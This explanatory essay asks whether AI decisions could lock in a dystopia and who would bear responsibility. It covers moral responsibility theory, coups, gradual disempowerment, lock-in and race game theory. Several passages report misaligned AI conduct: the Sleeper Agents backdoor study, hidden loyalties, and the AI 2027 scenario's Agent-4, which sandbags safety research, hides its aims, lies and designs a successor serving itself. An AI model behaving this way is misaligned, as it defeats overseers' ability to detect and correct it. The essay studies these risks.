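# Whether choices about AI could lead to dystopia, and who would be responsible

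## What is being claimed, and what responsibility requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, programming or scientific research. A handful of companies build the most capable general systems, known as frontier AI, and governments buy these systems and write the rules for them. Many people who follow the field think that AI could leave the world in a bad state for a long time, and that the fault would lie with those now building it, funding it or allowing it. Others answer that nobody's choices much affect how technology develops, so nobody is to blame.

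Persson and Hedlund (2021) wrote in *The future of AI in our hands* that whether AI proves beneficial or dangerous depends largely on what people decide, and that decisions at this early stage matter for its long-term direction. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued instead that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

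### The argument step by step

People who blame AI companies or governments for a bad future rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the futures that AI could realistically bring would be dystopian.
2. Whether one of them comes about depends on decisions that people are making now.
3. The danger is foreseeable: a reasonable person in the position of those deciding, with the evidence available, would take the risk into account.
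4. Identifiable people or groups make those decisions and could decide otherwise.
5. So those people or groups are responsible, both for preventing such a future and for the outcome if it comes.

Opponents of this argument reject different premises. Barnett and colleagues deny both that present decisions settle where AI ends up and that the destination is bad, since they expect full automation to bring abundance and cures that greatly lengthen lives. One can accept the first denial without the second. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is also a self-described technological determinist, though of a different sort, and fears AI for exactly that reason. Keller argues that once governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, good lives for those citizens would depend on the kindness of rulers or on the power of people who produce nothing of economic value, and that neither is reliable.

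The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* raises a milder doubt about the first premise. It is skeptical of stories about machines that remake the galaxy or all-knowing bureaucracies, and expects the possible futures to be messier and more varied. That is a reason to distrust any one detailed picture of disaster, but it does little to weaken the premise, which requires only that some realistic futures be dystopian.

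The main rival to the second premise is technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and competition set the course of technology more than decisions do. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies to Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, and so choose a direction even if they cannot stop technology as a whole. Someone who rejects determinism could still doubt the premise, because the effects of today's decisions may fade as later generations make their own. Anyone who defends the premise therefore needs to explain lock-in, the process by which an early choice becomes very hard or impossible to reverse.

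Some critics doubt that AI's effects are foreseeable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a camp of "strong" sceptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they place close to this camp, limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. But the third premise requires less than a forecast. A builder who skips a load test can still know enough to be at fault, even though he cannot predict the bridge's collapse. And if determinists such as Barnett and colleagues are right that anyone who looks can see full automation coming, decision-makers can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

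Other opponents accept all this but deny that anyone in particular could decide otherwise. A company that slows down may lose its place to a rival. Or the decision may be spread across so many consumers and voters that no single person can make it (whether a group can be responsible at all is also disputed). A few philosophers would accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, because they think nobody ever deserves blame for anything.

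The argument has another weak point. Each premise may be true of someone without all of them being true of any one person. The researcher who sees the danger may have no power over a system's release, and the executive who has that power may not have understood the warning. Philosophers of technology call this the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Even so, many of those involved could have acted differently.

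### What counts as a dystopia

A dystopia here means a lasting state of the world in which people survive but most live badly or without freedom, and which is very hard to leave. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats it as one of three ways in which humanity could permanently lose its potential. The other two are extinction and unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive but civilisation does not. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A cruel government that falls after twenty years is a calamity, but it doesn't last long enough to be a dystopia in this sense. Even a very stable one that rules a single country, as in North Korea, doesn't qualify, because the rest of the world remains outside it.

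Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and a page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives an example of each kind.

- **Wanted by nobody.** The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All of them hate the system, and each complies for fear of the others.
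- **Imposed by a few.** George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a ruling party holds total power over everyone else, is the familiar case.
- **Wanted by most.** People hand over more and more activity to uploaded minds or AI agents, which turn out to have no conscious experience. The economy flourishes, and in the end nobody is there to enjoy it.

In the last example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, uploaded minds break up into standard modules, largely because of economic pressure: modules that fit a common standard cooperate better and produce more. Bostrom calls the scenario's protagonists "mindless outsourcers." The scenario lies somewhere between dystopia and extinction, and it fits the definition above awkwardly because its end state contains no people who live badly.

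How easily blame can be assigned also differs among the three kinds of dystopia. When a few people impose one, the culprits are obvious. In Alexander's example, every citizen both enforces the system and suffers under it, and none of them wanted the result. When most people want the dystopia, those who brought it about may have meant well throughout, and the inhabitants may never complain.

Which futures count as dystopian depends partly on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might call a world dystopian if it stayed forever at the living standard of today's most privileged people, because it would forgo nearly all the value it could have achieved. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering may not see Bostrom's unconscious civilisation as a catastrophe. The narrower definition, on which most people live badly or unfreely, avoids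 most of these disputes and makes the first premise easier to defend, because few moral theories would call such a world acceptable.

### When someone is responsible

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings, which *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas, 2023) distinguishes: having caused something, having a duty concerning it, and deserving praise or blame for it. If Suzy pushes open a door and knocks down Billy, who was standing behind it, she has caused his fall but may not deserve blame for it. She might have been under hypnosis, with no control over what she did, or she might not reasonably have known that anyone was there.

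Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act one way or another. The premises about present decisions, foreseeability and the power to decide otherwise correspond to these conditions, each of which philosophers contest.

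On the strictest standard of knowledge, a person is responsible only if they are aware that the act is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* includes weaker options, such as believing that the act has the features that make it wrong, or merely being able to notice them. An AI developer who sincerely believes a system is safe escapes blame on the strictest standard but may not on the weakest. Foreseeability, as the third premise uses it, is closer to the weakest standard because it depends on what a reasonable person would have considered.

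What a reasonable person would consider also changes with experience. In the early days of the internet, a programmer released an experimental "worm", code that copies itself, and it spread much faster than he had expected. It was debatable whether he had been negligent, because the computing community then had little experience of worms, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

The control condition is harder to settle. The fourth premise makes the natural assumption that blame requires the ability to have done otherwise, but a case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1969, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, suggests that it doesn't. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to perform. Black will manipulate Jones's deliberation if he wavers, but Jones acts for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible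 even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones would do. If earlier causes already ensured the decision, the example presupposes determinism, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing ensured it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. If Frankfurt is right, the fourth premise is too strict, and a company that eagerly builds a dangerous system might be at fault even if something would have forced it to build the system anyway.

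Demirtas goes further and drops the causal condition. On his view, blame depends only on what is internal to the person, so two developers who take the same gamble with the same knowledge deserve equal blame, even if only one gamble ends in disaster. He concludes that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, since that is at most a consequence of human acts, though he adds that punishment and compensation may still be just. His view covers only individuals, not companies or states. One can accept his argument only in part and still agree that people can be blamed for running a risk before any harm occurs.

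Persson and Hedlund distinguish backward-looking from forward-looking responsibility. The first means deserving praise or blame for what has already happened, and the second is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. Each can lead to the other, since someone who neglects a duty becomes blameworthy, and someone who causes a problem usually acquires a duty to fix it. Persson and Hedlund regard the steering of AI as more future-oriented than climate policy, which deals with a problem that people have to a large extent already caused.

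The two directions do not have the same conditions. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning did nothing to cause the emergency and still ought to help. In the same way a government that has never trained an AI system may have a duty to guard against the dangers of those that others train. What such a duty does require is ability, by the old principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Hedlund add that whoever assigns a duty must also concede the influence needed to fulfil it. They imagine an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances and then forbids it to take financial decisions, which would be both irrational and unfair. They also point out that ability can grow. A regulator that lacks technical staff this year can hire some, so "we were not able to" may be a good excuse once and a poor one later. (How such duties divide among companies, governments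 and the public depends on further principles, of which ability is only one.)

No AI dystopia exists, so nobody can yet deserve blame for one. For now, the argument can establish only that there is a duty to prevent one, and that those already taking unreasonable risks deserve blame for taking them.

### Three meanings of "it is not up to us"

People who say that the future of AI is not up to us may be making a point about free will, about technology, or about how little influence one person has. They often shift from one of these points to another.

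The point about free will starts from causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human decisions. Peter van Inwagen's version of the argument is the best known. If determinism is true, he argues, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists, including the ancient Stoics and David Hume, reply that people are free when they act as they choose without compulsion, and that a choice with earlier causes is still a choice.

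The debate about AI can leave this dispute aside. If determinism is true, it applies to a burglary as much as to the release of a frontier model, so it cannot show that AI is a special field in which nobody is to blame. People who reject the idea of deserved blame can also keep much of the practice of holding others responsible. Derk Pereboom rejects that idea but still defends some forms of blaming because they protect potential victims, repair relationships or improve character. A duty to prevent a dystopia can rest on grounds like these.

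The point about technology is different, and closer to fatalism than to causal determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines fatalism as the thesis that certain events will occur no matter what we do. Causal determinism does not imply this, because our decisions may be among the causes. The ancient "idle argument" relies on confusing the two. It holds that a sick man need not call a doctor, since he is fated either to recover or to die, but the doctor's visit may be what makes him recover.

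Barnett and colleagues need the "no matter what" version of the claim, in which the world would arrive at full automation even if companies and governments chose quite differently. Unlike older fatalists, who appealed to the gods, they base this on physical limits and economic incentives, so historical evidence can support or weaken their claim. They grant that people may delay or regulate a technology, and they describe the remaining choice as whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. A delay could matter a great deal to anyone worried about dystopia, if people used the time to prepare. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This makes the "no matter what" version harder to defend, because an outcome that depends on what people believe about it is not fixed in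 the way a physical property is.

The third point concerns counterfactual difference, meaning how the outcome changes because one person or company acted. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may expect to be replaced within weeks. Even if that is true, a thousand resignations, or one law, might still change the course of the technology. People often make the mistake of inferring "nothing anyone does will change this" from "nothing I do will change this". Only the reverse inference is valid, because if nothing humanity did could change the outcome, nothing one engineer did could change it either. Even where the engineer's excuse is a good one, it does not automatically extend to the company's board or to a head of government, whose decisions may well change what happens.

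## How present decisions could lead to lasting bad futures

For present decisions to cause a lasting dystopia, a chain of events must lead from those decisions to the dystopia, and something must then prevent recovery. Writers on AI have described three such chains in detail. A small group could use AI to seize power. Governments and companies could gradually stop needing people, who would then lose influence over those institutions. Or a developer in a hurry could lose control of its AI systems. None of these chains has occurred, so evidence can support individual steps but not a whole chain.

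### A few people seize power

People who want to take over a country have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to keep the ministries running, and enough of the public to go along. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove this need, since whoever controlled it could replace the people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or chief executive, systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and powerful abilities, such as weapons design or hacking, that only a few people can use.

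The path starts when an AI company decides whom its systems obey. Developers write documents that set out how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. Someone has to decide whether the model should do whatever the chief executive asks or refuse to help anyone take power illegally. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a hypothetical leading company whose document is vague on this point and seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. A few executives and security staff could go further and secretly train the models to serve only them, while the models still claimed to obey the company and the government.

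Whether a small group could secretly train an AI model to be loyal to them depends on who may inspect the training. A company's board can insist that no small team changes a model unobserved, and a government can require outside audits. Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that developers can plant a hidden rule and that ordinary methods may fail to remove it, although such a rule is much simpler than working for years on a plotter's behalf.

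Governments decide on what terms the army, police and civil service use AI. A defence ministry can require autonomous weapons to refuse unlawful orders, and it can buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one company's models. Legislators can write such requirements into law. If nobody takes these steps and AI comes to do most of the work of these institutions, a would-be dictator will need few people's cooperation.

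Finally, someone has to try to seize power. *AI 2027* suggests how a chief executive or a president might persuade themselves to do it. The chief executive thinks the president may soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so it is safer to act first. The president thinks that nobody voted for the chief executive, and also concludes that it is safer to act first. In the scenario, those who are tempted hold back, partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

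The motives for using AI to seize power have historical precedent. Coups are common, and elected leaders have often dismantled the limits on their own power. It is still conjecture that AI could replace a whole army and civil service. If it could not, an AI-assisted coup would face the same obstacles as any other.

Even a successful coup would not lead to a dystopia unless the country then came to dominate all the others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a reason to think it might: if AI speeds up its own improvement, even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. Rival states with nuclear weapons and AI of their own would have strong reasons to prevent this, but we can only guess whether they could.

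### Institutions stop needing people

A dystopia could also come about without anyone seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but that a less visible reason matters more, namely that these institutions depend on human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because companies need their work. Governments, too, built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

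AI could replace people in each of these roles, and in each case somebody has to decide to let it.

| Institution | What it now needs from people | Decision that ends the need | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Labour and judgement | Giving AI the work, and later authority over hiring, suppliers and investment | Managers and investors |
| Treasuries | Taxes on wages | Relying on taxes from AI profits instead | Legislators and finance ministries |
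| Armies and police | Officers who can refuse an order | Automating surveillance and the use of force | Heads of government and their ministers |
| Courts and ministries | Officials who apply rules with discretion | Letting AI draft, interpret and apply the law | Legislators, ministers and judges |
| Culture | Authors, audiences and friends | Producing, choosing and conversing through AI | Media companies and individual users |

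Most of these decisions would look sensible to the person making them. A company that keeps people in charge of every purchase may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival if it holds back. Some of the damage can come before the automation. If companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes that outcome more likely.

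The early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might stay rich through investments or state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It is not clearly a dystopia, since most people might live well. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as economic statistics show strong growth.

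*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a bad future in which AI becomes capable, then spreads widely, displaces workers and leaves them unable to pay for what they need to survive. On this analysis, much of the protection has to come late in this sequence, from how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs. That puts more of the responsibility on governments than on developers.

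Redistribution is the obvious protection, but if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government when it no longer depends on them. It then matters even more who controls the government and whether voters can still remove those in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one institution to another, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the overall process.

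Their best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil made it rich. Institutions built while a government depends on its citizens can apparently survive when it comes to depend on them less. But Norway still relies on its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and no country's history shows what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens for anything.

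In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that institutions would hand over control in this way. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use it. The last step takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect many chances to notice and correct mistakes. They also expect companies to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business.

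Kulveit and colleagues claim the opposite, that close human oversight is a competitive disadvantage. Each side is probably right about some kinds of work. Oversight helps a company compete when mistakes are expensive and the company bears the cost, as an airline does when maintenance goes wrong. It helps much less when speed matters and the harm falls on outsiders. Slow adoption is less reassuring here than it might seem, because gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, and the extra decades help only if people use them to prevent it.

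Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist a gradual decline caused by AI. Jedlička complains that scenarios of such a decline include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows it, as if the public would not react. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already bargained and struck over AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than those earlier rebels did. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, and considers open conflict a real possibility.

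Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. The "global and permanent" loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen under all of these systems.

Divergence between regions is a stronger objection to the scenario than resistance. One large region that kept its people in charge would be enough to prevent a dystopia, provided it could withstand pressure from the others. Resistance is less reliable. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work by withholding labour, which employers in this scenario no longer need.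 Resistance would therefore have to succeed early, while workers and soldiers are still needed.

The incentives that would begin this process are already visible, but the claim that they would together lead to people permanently losing influence is conjecture. It depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything, and on no large country choosing to keep people in charge despite the disadvantages.

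### A developer loses control

*AI 2027* describes an unusually precise decision point, a committee vote. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival DeepCent is about two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4. Roughly 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but it could distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty only in a narrow area that the company could check. Agent-4 ends up with aims that differ from those its developers wrote down.

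OpenBrain's safety team finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at certain safety research tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the undisturbed copies had been holding back. Probes of the system's internal workings also pick up a suspicious amount of activity related to deception and takeover. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government joins the company's leaders in an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

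In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and by the end of 2027 people have lost any plausible chance of regaining control. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, two of the ten members switch their votes and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. The staff cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They then shut Agent-4 down and build a less capable system whose reasoning people can read.

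The vote illustrates how much could depend on a single decision, but it is not evidence that a real outcome will depend on one, because the authors wrote the story to branch there. They also think it very plausible that a system like Agent-4 would escape detection, in which case a committee would have nothing to vote on.

Several earlier decisions in the scenario matter as much as the vote to continue. OpenBrain's researchers let Agent-4 reason in an internal code that no person could read. Its leaders put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity and kept only about ten experienced safety researchers on the project. American diplomats did not take up China's interest in an arms control treaty. After the vote, China offered major concessions in return for a pause, and the US president turned them down. If this story came true, it would be odd to blame only the six people who voted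 to continue.

The disaster in *AI 2027* is extinction rather than dystopia, but for a year or two beforehand, most people live in luxury on a generous state income and control nothing important. If the world stayed that way, people would be unfree, though most of them might not object.

In the AI 2027 ending in which people survive, the steps that save them from the AI also make it much easier for a few people to seize power. OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' computing power to protect its lead while it slows down, and its share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Five to ten executives and a similar number of officials, including the president, end up in charge of the most powerful AI systems in existence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes this as the default result if the technical safety work succeeds.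 The group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but one could fairly call its rule "technofeudalism".

The scenario does not recommend its slowdown ending. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team behind the scenario has since published a plan it does recommend. In that plan, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives only in 2040. Several companies in several countries would develop it openly, so that power does not collect in one place. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade in which people solve the safety problems and keep the whole process reversible.

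*AI 2027* can now be partly checked against events. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced it, estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. Some predictions had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one, and American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. The project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. These checks mostly concern speed. They lend some support to the scenario's setting but do not test its central claim, that a very capable system would acquire aims of its own and hide them successfully.

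Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this path too, arguing that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. This describes well how hospitals and banks buy software. It fits *AI 2027* less well, because the important events in that scenario take place inside one company, which can put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for customers. A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave later if it behaves well in order to gain trust. The disagreement is therefore about how far AI research can accelerate inside a laboratory that has little contact with the rest of the economy. Even in the scenario, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how fast the 300,000 copies can advance the research.

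### How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

An early choice can lock people in without anyone using force. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed this with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Imagine two technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single choice. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Everyone also gains 0.5 for each earlier person who chose the same technology, perhaps because a popular technology has more spare parts and more people who know how to repair it. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets:

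- 8 + 0.5*a* from choosing A
- 10 + 0.5*b* from choosing B

Someone who prefers B does better by choosing A when 8 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, or when *a* − *b* is greater than 4. So once A leads by more than four adopters, even people who prefer B choose A. Likewise, people who prefer A choose B once B leads by more than four.

Until one technology leads by five users, everyone picks their own favourite, and the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. (This assumes that people who prefer the trailing technology still choose it at a lead of exactly four, when they are indifferent between the two.) Once the lead reaches five, everyone who arrives later chooses the leader, so the gap only grows. The lead eventually reaches five, on average after 25 people have chosen.

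The two technologies start with equal chances of winning. If the first person happens to choose A, A's chance rises to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%. A single choice can therefore matter a good deal early on, but it changes nothing after lock-in. The early adopters don't need to intend the result or even know it is at stake.

Lock-in can also persist after the losing option becomes the better one. Suppose A leads by 20, and B then improves so that it is worth 5 more to everybody. A newcomer who prefers B would gain 7 from its qualities but lose 10 from its smaller following, and so would still choose A. Everyone would be better off if everyone used B, but nobody will switch alone. An organization that could move everyone together could end the lock-in. The railways of the American South did something like this in 1886, when they shifted thousands of miles of track to almost the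 standard width in about two days.

Railways also show that politics can decide an outcome that the model leaves to chance. Jedlička recounts that Parliament ended the competition between rival British track widths with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, where more than twenty widths had been in use, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička expects some early decisions about AI to have similarly lasting effects, including what data companies train on and whether they publish their models.

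Arthur's result depends on the bonus a technology gains from each earlier adopter. Without it, people keep choosing according to their own taste, early luck averages out, and each of the two technologies ends up with about half the users. Anyone who predicts that AI will produce lock-in therefore has to say what would provide a similar bonus. For a company deciding whether to automate, it may come from suppliers and competitors having already done so. But the model only explains why a choice becomes hard to reverse. A determined government can fix an awkward railway track width, while a lasting dystopia would need something much stronger to hold it in place.

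### What AI could add to lock-in

Even dictatorships backed by force have fallen. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. It opened that November. The Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. Such cases are the best reason to doubt that any political order is permanent.

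Authoritarian regimes have ended in several ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In Leipzig in October 1989, security forces faced about 70,000 demonstrators and did not shoot, and the East German leadership collapsed within weeks. Other regimes changed because a ruler died and the successor wanted something different. MacAskill argues that AI could weaken all of these causes, so past upheaval is a weaker guide to the future than we might think. History could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot.

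He takes the central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work that people can. Suppose that a power which already dominates the world wants to make its constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
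2. It gives that system authority over the army and the police, which by then consist of AIs and robots, and has it stop anyone from building rivals.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it starts up an original copy to check that later versions have not drifted from their purpose.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Such a system has nobody in the position of the officers in Leipzig. Citizens also lose their remaining leverage, because a government that needs neither their taxes nor their service has little to fear from a strike or mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government might predict protests and break them up before they gather strength.

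Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large and lasting drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. Only a few of the many outcomes that were possible beforehand remain likely. MacAskill likes this definition because it covers rulers who could change course but never will. People living under such rulers would find it no easier to escape than if change were impossible.

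If a government could make itself secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive choice could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, and it might look like an ordinary emergency measure, such as mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons.

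The argument that an AI-enforced dictatorship could be permanent has several weak points. It requires an AI that keeps its assigned goal for centuries, which nobody knows how to build. The third path, in which a developer loses control, happens because nobody has solved that problem, whereas a permanent dictatorship would require somebody to have solved it. The same system therefore cannot pose both dangers at their worst. A perfectly loyal AI could also harm its rulers by enforcing rules that no longer made sense. Constitutions last partly because judges and officials reinterpret them to fit circumstances that their drafters never imagined. Checking new versions of the AI against the original would prevent drift, but it would not fix an outdated rule.

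Competition from outside would also have to end. This could happen because one power dominates or, as MacAskill suggests, because defence becomes so much easier than attack that every government is safe within its own borders. In the second case, some good governments and some terrible ones might last indefinitely, which falls short of a worldwide dystopia.

No past regime had tools like these, so the fall of every earlier empire does not prove that the next one must fall. But nobody has ever made a political order permanent, and the argument that someone could relies entirely on reasoning about technology that does not exist. Permanence is the most speculative part of all three paths. AI could much more plausibly help a bad government last several decades longer than it otherwise would. Even without AI, the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s.

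MacAskill does not think all lock-in is bad. Two countries might want an AI to enforce a treaty between them so that neither has to fear cheating or war, and the treaty need not be permanent. Whoever drafts a rule for machines to enforce can give it an expiry date or name the people who may repeal it. Negotiators and legislators can make that choice while enforcement still depends on people who might refuse to carry it out.

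## How competition produces results that nobody wants

In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain hesitate to stop using a system they have reason to distrust, because a rival is about two months behind. Real developers also say they cannot slow down while others press ahead, and they may well be sincere. Two developers can both rush even though each would prefer that both were careful. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how this can happen and when it need not.

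### Two games

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to be careful or rush, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Promising each other to be careful doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

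Now suppose that rushing alone is less attractive, perhaps because it could cause a disaster that would ruin the winner too.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best by matching what it expects B to do, whether that is being careful or rushing. Both being careful and both rushing are Nash equilibria, which means that neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Both developers prefer the outcome in which both are careful, and only doubt about the other would keep them from it. With these numbers, A should be careful whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

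The way to slow a race depends on the racers' incentives. If each side does better by racing whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), an agreement needs penalties large enough to make racing the worse choice. If each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is too (an assurance game), reliable evidence of the other's care may be enough.

### Which game is the AI race?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how a single race can be either game. In their model for the research organisation RAND, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, both face a greater risk of catastrophe.

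Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first, but a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. Accelerating alone therefore adds 25 percentage points to a country's chance of getting the extra 8, an expected gain of 2. The result depends on whether the shared harm is smaller or larger than 2.

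| What a country can expect | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | 3 | 1 |
| Both rush | 5 | 3 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 1 and an assurance game if it is 3. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a rushing one, and *c* is the shared cost.

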